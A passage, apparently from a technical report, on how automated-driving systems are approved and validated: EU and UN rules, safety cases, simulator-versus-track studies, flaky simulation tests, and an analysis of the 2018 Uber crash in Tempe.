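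The regulation sets no numerical limit on how far a simulation may differ from reality. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and justifies it. A single figure would make little sense for both a brake model and a rain model, but leaving the choice to the manufacturer means the authority needs enough expertise to recognise a tolerance that is too loose. The authority may run its own physical tests to check the toolchain, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence with its own.

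### What changed in the EU in 2026

Until 2026, driverless vehicles could enter the EU market only under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking so that manufacturers could sell cars with this feature in larger numbers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* then allowed unlimited-series approval of these cars from late June 2026. The limit still applies to robotaxis and other driverless vehicles approved under the small-series scheme. Neither amendment changed the rules on simulation.

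A car that parks itself may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, without the exceptions allowed in faster traffic. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind bends and at the top and bottom of ramps to see whether the car stops.

The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can detect a standing child but not a crawling one, a test with a figure of a standing child will not reveal the problem. The authority can demand additional scenarios, and this gap seems an obvious reason to do so.

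### The United Nations method

The UN's method for assessing automated driving has five parts, usually called pillars. Each covers some of what the others leave open.

| Pillar | What an assessor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the design and the company's processes deal with known hazards | Whether the vehicle behaves as the documents describe |
| Virtual tests | How the system behaves in thousands of cases, including dangerous ones | Whether the simulator matches the vehicle |
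| Track tests | How the real vehicle behaves in chosen cases | How it behaves in ordinary traffic |
| Road tests | How it behaves among real road users | How it handles rare events |
| In-service monitoring | What goes wrong after release, including hazards that nobody listed | Nothing is learned until people are already exposed |

The EU rules contain all five. For monitoring, a manufacturer must report critical collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. It must also report every year on whether the vehicles perform as the pre-approval assessment indicated.

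The UN turned the method into two legal texts in June 2026. One is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), a template that countries can write into their own law. Twelve parties, including the EU, the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted to establish it on 24 June, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that reproduces UN session reports.

The other text is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it and lets them recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because governments still had time to object. A UN committee adopted the text in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to a legal notice from the UN (2026), the Secretary-General received draft Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless objections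 prevent this within six months of notification.

Both texts require the manufacturer to show, in a safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor may do so under the GTR. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks.

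The drafts give fixed tests a smaller role than the EU regulation does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This gives assessors more freedom to investigate weak points, but two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same vehicle.

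Late amendments to the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, brought the two checks closer together. Manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. They must also describe how the system responds to failures, with the same four kinds of design provision as the EU rules. Guidance on what evidence is sufficient was still in draft when the texts passed. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right while so much depends on interpretation.

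### UL 4600 and the case against fixed tables

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case has to address. It doesn't set a pass mark for performance or prescribe any particular test. An independent assessor judges whether the case's argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

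A safety case that conforms to UL 4600 might use a million simulated journeys or a thousand, as long as the developer can justify the number. Two conforming vehicles are therefore not necessarily equally safe. The advantage is that developers cannot pass by tuning a system to a known list of cases, and the assessor can reject evidence that meets a numerical target but does not support the claim.

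The German research project ExamAI, which studied how to test and audit artificial intelligence, argued for this kind of assessment for AI-based safety functions. Traditional functional safety standards contain tables of recommended measures for each integrity level, which an assessor can check a project against. ExamAI concluded that such fixed tables do not suit AI-based functions. It argued that developers should write an assurance case, a structured argument like a safety case, and that auditors should examine it.

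A table of measures is useful when engineers know from long experience how much each one helps. They have that experience with code walkthroughs in conventional software, but nobody can say in general how much robustness training reduces the number of missed pedestrians, because the effect depends on the network, the images and the road. Salay and Czarnecki found that most of the verification methods in ISO 26262 are no longer useful when people cannot read the implementation, which supports ExamAI's view.

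A skilled writer can make a weak system look safe in an assurance case. An assurance case also takes longer to audit than a table, and the result depends more on who audits it. One compromise, which UL 4600 uses for its topics, is to keep the list but require the developer to address each item or explain why it does not apply, with no credit merely for addressing it. A few fixed tests, such as the EU's cut-in requirement, can then catch unsafe cars that have persuasive assurance cases.

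### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. The country voted for the GTR. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that each party voting for it is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. For now, federal oversight depends mostly on what happens after release. In 2026, NHTSA applied to renew its crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles in a less burdensome form.

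The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires a company to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the detailed approval process is still in preparation. The UK helped lead the UN group that drafted the GTR and voted for the regulation, which has almost the same safety benchmark as the Act.

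China is writing a national regulation based on the GTR. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national regulatory system, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. After the June vote, China said it was willing to implement the GTR. A manufacturer that has prepared a safety case for the UN rules will probably have to meet further specific requirements in China.

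### Who should do the checking

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer carries out the hazard analysis and most of the testing. A technical service or the approval authority checks the work, and the authority decides whether to approve the vehicle. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval. The practical question is how much the technical service or authority should check for itself.

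Developers know the system best, but they also choose what to measure. SMIRK's team tested against a looser limit than its own requirement, and outsiders know this only because the team published both figures. An outside assessor can look for such changes in unpublished work, bring a separate list of hazards and choose tests that the developers have not seen. An assessor also has less to lose if the launch is late, but is not fully independent, because the manufacturer usually pays the technical service.

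Manufacturers object that outside assessment is expensive. Spot checks reduce the cost, but they are much better at revealing careless work than a rare mistake. Suppose a safety case contains 200 arguments, and an assessor picks 20 at random and recognises any flaw in them. If 20 of the 200 are flawed, the assessor has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only two are flawed, the chance is 19%. Assessors should always examine the arguments that address the most severe hazards, and sample the rest at random. Mutual recognition also spreads the cost, because one approval under the UN Regulation can serve many countries.

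The EU regulation limits the problem of trade secrets by dividing the documents into three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and the authority receives a fuller package. The confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, which must open it for inspection, for example at its own offices, and keep it for ten years after production ends. This gives assessors access to the training records that the outside reviewers of Apollo lacked. Independent researchers and the public don't get this access and still have to trust the assessor's verdict.

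Frequent software updates are harder to deal with. If a company releases a version every two weeks and an assessment takes three months, every assessment is out of date by the time it is finished. To address this, the EU approves the manufacturer's processes as well as the product. The manufacturer must have a certified process for software updates, give the software a new identifier when its relevant functions change, and renew the certificate for its safety management system at least every three years. It must also report changes to sensors, which require further assessment.

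A sound development process can still produce a worse version, so it helps to repeat the simulation tests after every update. This can be quick, because 10,000 one-minute scenarios take ten minutes on 1,000 computers. Reviewers of conventional software can limit themselves to the parts that changed. But when engineers retrain a neural network, all its weights may change while the architecture diagram stays the same, so reviewers have to re-examine the training data and the evidence behind each AI-safety practice.

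That requires assessors who understand machine learning. The EU regulation requires competence in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and an understanding of the links with cybersecurity. It does not mention machine learning, so an assessor could meet the stated requirements without having examined a training set. The March 2026 amendment left this clause unchanged.

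## Comparing the verdicts with real vehicles

An assessor who approves a vehicle assumes that verdicts from documents and simulators will hold on the road. The direct way to check a simulation verdict is to repeat the case with a real vehicle. This is slow and expensive, so such comparisons tend to be small.

### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made this comparison with a self-driving Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. They built in the LGSVL simulator a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping and how long they hesitate. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car, which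 is 2.1 metres from the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team picked seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation. Three had passed but were close to failing cases, so a small change in the pedestrian's timing could have reversed the verdict. The other two had passed, as had the cases around them.

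| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Pass, close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Pass, surrounded by passes | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The fail verdicts therefore held in 63% of track runs and the pass verdicts in 93%. In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy.

In the case that wrongly passed, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one track run the real car came within 1.94 metres. The simulated distance was not a warning sign, because one of the cases surrounded by passes had a smaller distance (5.45 metres). The wrongly passed case did have failures near it, so an assessor who receives a single simulated pass should ask what happened in the cases around it.

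The one miss in 15 matters because the simulation passed far more cases than it failed. If the track rates held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 passes. The true number is probably lower, since ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to failures. But even at a miss rate of only 1.3%, there would be as many unsafe cases among the passes as among the failures. The other five runs were all safe, but by the formula for runs without a failure, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

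The track tests were also inconclusive. In four runs of one case, the smallest distance ranged from 2.06 metres, which was the collision, to 6.19 metres, so an authority that witnesses a single run could see either result.

Some of this variation came from the equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues also list errors in the car's starting position, a simulated lidar that returns fewer points than the real one, and the use of a different computer to run Apollo in the car. To remove the timing errors, they fed the timings recorded in four track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times.

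The real and simulated paths still differed. Their largest gap averaged 5 to 11 on a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave. Recordings like these can also improve a simulator, an approach that *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) calls Real2Sim.

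Replaying the six unsafe track runs revealed several causes. In four of them, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulation that gives the software everyone's true position, as the tests of the four autopilots did, could not have reproduced that collision.

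About eight people spent a full day on the track work, half of it setting up and half doing around 25 runs. At that rate, repeating thousands of simulated cases on a track is impractical.

### A small car and its simulated copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could do far more physical runs because they used a 1:16-scale car. One of three neural networks steered it around an 11-metre track at up to 5 km/h. A simulator reproduced the car, its camera and the track. In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and in reality.

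The team then degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changed brightness, and drove one lap per setting in simulation and one with the real car. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, where it left and whether it recovered. The scores matched in 58% of the 285 settings, while the real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

The most useful figure for an assessor is how often the real car failed after a pass in simulation. Of the 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, 25 (29%) made the real car leave it, and in 21 of those it did not recover. This miss rate is much higher than on the Californian track, though these tests were designed to push the networks beyond their training.

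Adversarial attacks on the images had the opposite effect. The simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 settings, and the real car did worse in none. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images weakens the attack. This simulator underestimated the effect of blur and overestimated the effect of attacks, so a developer cannot correct simulation results with a single safety factor.

The team trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and real cars did not run the same software. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from what the networks learned rather than from the simulator's physics or graphics.

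The study also found no statistically significant difference in steering commands between the two environments, but it did find one in the cars' positions on the track. The motors, tyres and falling battery voltage affect how a car responds to each command, and small differences add up. A team that validated its simulator by comparing only steering commands would have judged the simulator accurate despite the difference in position.

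Fewer physical tests are needed if simulation can indicate which passes to doubt. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during the simulated laps, and proposed repeating on the real car only the passes with above-median uncertainty. This would have cut the 86 physical tests to 42 and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. They put the missed severe failures at 5%, which is four out of all 86 settings, but those four are 19% of the 21 severe failures.

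### Two simulators, one system

Testers without a real vehicle can at least check whether two simulators agree. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

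In each simulator, a search program produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. The team called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. There were 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The team then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Scenarios found in | Repeated in | Unsafe verdicts that held | Safe verdicts that held |
|---|---|---|---|
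| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

Two simulators can therefore produce the same failure rate but different failing cases. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. A developer looking for the cause of PeVi's failures would also have drawn different conclusions from each simulator. The only pattern that held in both was that PeVi failed whenever the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

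Borg and colleagues suspect that the simulators' movement and sensor models caused the differences in results. The pedestrians also differed, as one simulator used a running man and the other a woman whose arms moved differently. Time to collision was the least consistent measure, differing by about 3.5 seconds or more in 30% of the scenarios from PreScan and 49% of those from Pro-SiVIC, partly because PeVi's software records a value of four seconds when its sensor detects nothing. The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning zone was much more consistent. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing pass criteria that depend less on how a simulator works internally.

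*Two is Better Than One* (2023) follows the first part of that advice by combining the results of two simulators for a lane-keeping system, giving priority to failures on which they agree. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated replica of a particular car, better than either simulator did alone. Because the replica is also a simulation, the result is only indirect evidence about real failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on the same expectation, that tests on which simulators agree are more reliable. This is reasonable unless the simulators leave out the same thing. For example, if neither models glare from a wet road, both will pass a test that the real car would fail because of the glare.

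### The same test, run again

A test can also pass in some simulator runs and fail in others although nobody has changed anything. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving software and ran each test ten times. The table gives the share of tests that both passed and failed.

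| Simulator and driving software | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several modules) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | (not tested) | (not tested) | (not tested) |

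The last row uses the same driving software as the row above it, but without traffic, obstacles or weather. The difference suggests that stable results in a simple test are a poor guide to how stable they will be in a more realistic test.

Discarding flaky tests removes the borderline cases that an assessor most needs to see. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1–5% of its tests that were flaky. But when two members of Amini's team watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible (the streets vanished). In most of the others, the car behaved plausibly but differently from run to run, for example by hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others.

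Repeating tests also changed the number of failures. When Amini and colleagues ran each Pylot test once, 19 tests failed the requirement to keep clear of other vehicles. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, 66 failed. Since 64 of 1,000 Pylot tests had given mixed verdicts on that requirement, nearly all of those 66 had probably also passed at least once.

If a case fails in one run out of ten, three runs, the number that Liu and colleagues used for each case in their driving test, have a 27% chance of revealing the failure. Ten runs have a 65% chance, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers can save time by repeating only those tests. The classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed flaky tests and false alarms, were between 82% and 96%.

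In a later study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) tried to separate the simulator's contribution from that of the driving software. They ran TransFuser++ in CARLA while controlling the network's own randomness, and repeated 128 benchmark scenarios ten times each. Results varied between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. At one four-way junction, the car passed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second, hit that car in a third, and hit both it and a motorcycle in a fourth.

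This figure is not directly comparable with those of Amini and colleagues, because Osikowicz and colleagues counted any change in the number of violations as variation. For example, a car that ran one red light in one run and two in the next counted as varying, although it failed both times.

The simpler simulator MetaDrive gave the same results each time a test was repeated. That makes it easier to use, but consistent results can still be wrong. Varying results were still a problem in common simulators in July 2026, when *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) listed physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing among the causes.

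Real cars vary too, as the track runs showed, so a simulator that never varied would not necessarily be more realistic. It is more sensible to report how often a case fails over many runs than to report a single pass or fail.

### The Tempe crash

Researchers choose the cases for experiments like these in advance, whereas a crash in traffic tests a design against a case that its developers may not have thought of. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. A test operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show.

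The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The SUV's records show no sensor or system failure. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
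|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

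Two design decisions explain the last column. The software predicted paths partly from an object's likely goal, such as following its lane, and it gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could infer from someone's movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed, so after each change it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement.

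A design review could have found both decisions if someone had written a requirement for people crossing between junctions. The reviewer would have looked for a mechanism that predicts their path and found one that depended on a stable classification. A reviewer searching just for heartbeats and sanity checks would have missed this performance insufficiency.

The braking design was a separate weakness. When avoiding a collision required hard or sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over, because Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If, after the delay, the SUV could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

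The software registered the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from that instant would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But the software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the SUV would still have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the one-second delay. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. These figures are rough, but a reviewer could have made the same calculations from the specification before any car drove.

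The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the SUV drove itself. The two systems' radars interfered with each other, which Uber fixed after the crash by changing its radar's frequency. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy. It is unclear from the specification alone whether Volvo's system would have prevented this crash, because it covered pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h), and the SUV approached at almost 45 mph.

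That left the operator as the main safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put a second person in each car, mainly to record events. A distracted driver may need about ten seconds to refocus, but only 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact. A reviewer who counted the operator as a safeguard would have needed evidence that operators kept watching. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

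### What a simulation would have needed

A simulation could have exposed the weakness without an injected hardware fault, but an ordinary pedestrian scenario might have missed it. The simulated person would have had to cross between junctions, preferably at night and pushing a bicycle. The simulator would also have had to send raw sensor data to the real perception software, because the changing classifications caused much of the problem. If a tester had supplied a correct and steady "pedestrian" label instead, the software might have predicted the person's path from their movement and passed the test.

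Testers who edit object lists could check for the same problem by changing an object's label about every half-second. None of the six types of error that Nascimento and colleagues injected at their intersection does this. The simulated car would also have needed the same settings as the real one, with the one-second delay on and Volvo's braking off, and an operator who did not react. With an attentive simulated operator, the test would probably have ended well, since the NTSB thinks an attentive real one could have avoided the crash or softened the impact.

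Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. The original software had detected her even earlier, so the improvement came from better classification and prediction rather than longer detection range. The result is encouraging, but Uber was testing its own repair on the one case the repair had to fix. A stronger test would vary her speed, her position and what she was pushing.

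### Hindsight and missing records

Identifying these four omissions after the crash does not show that a review would have picked them out in time. They look obvious now, but before the crash they were a few decisions among a great many, and a reviewer might have listed dozens of other weaknesses that never hurt anyone.

Some evidence suggests that the hazard in this case could have been foreseen. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people while the cars were driving themselves. The median beside the crash site had signs forbidding pedestrians to cross and a brick pattern that looked like a path. Anyone describing the ODD from the roadside would have had reason to list this hazard.

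The accident record contained no such warning. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving. None involved hitting a pedestrian, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. If the trips are treated as independent trials, 50,000 without hitting a pedestrian would support a claim of at most one such crash in about 17,000 trips. At that rate, a fleet of 40 cars each making ten trips a day could still hit a pedestrian every six weeks. The claim would also apply only to the software and its operators together, because operators took over when they noticed danger.

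Crashes are also a selected sample. Investigators examine a fatal collision in detail, while the same software error on an empty road may leave only a line in a log. Crashes that a review prevents are missing from the sample entirely. If a review in 2017 had led Uber to make its software handle people crossing between junctions, the SUV would have slowed down and nobody would have recorded a success for the review.

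The track and small-car experiments compared simulation verdicts with real vehicles, but they did not include design reviews. A similar comparison for reviews would have to record the verdict on every requirement before release and then trace each later failure to a requirement. Suppose a review marks 38 requirements as met and 20 as unmet, the totals for Apollo's perception system. If 6 later failures trace to the first group and 12 to the second, the unmet requirements have nearly four times as many failures per requirement, so the review's verdicts had some predictive value. Failures that trace to no requirement should be counted separately, and these would include the Tempe crash if no requirement covered people crossing between junctions.

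Such a study would be hard to interpret because developers normally repair the faults a review finds. The better they do this, the fewer failures trace to the unmet requirements, which makes a useful review look worthless. Researchers could partly avoid this by testing the version the reviewers read, before any repairs, on a closed track or in simulation, but the results of those tests do not always hold on the road.
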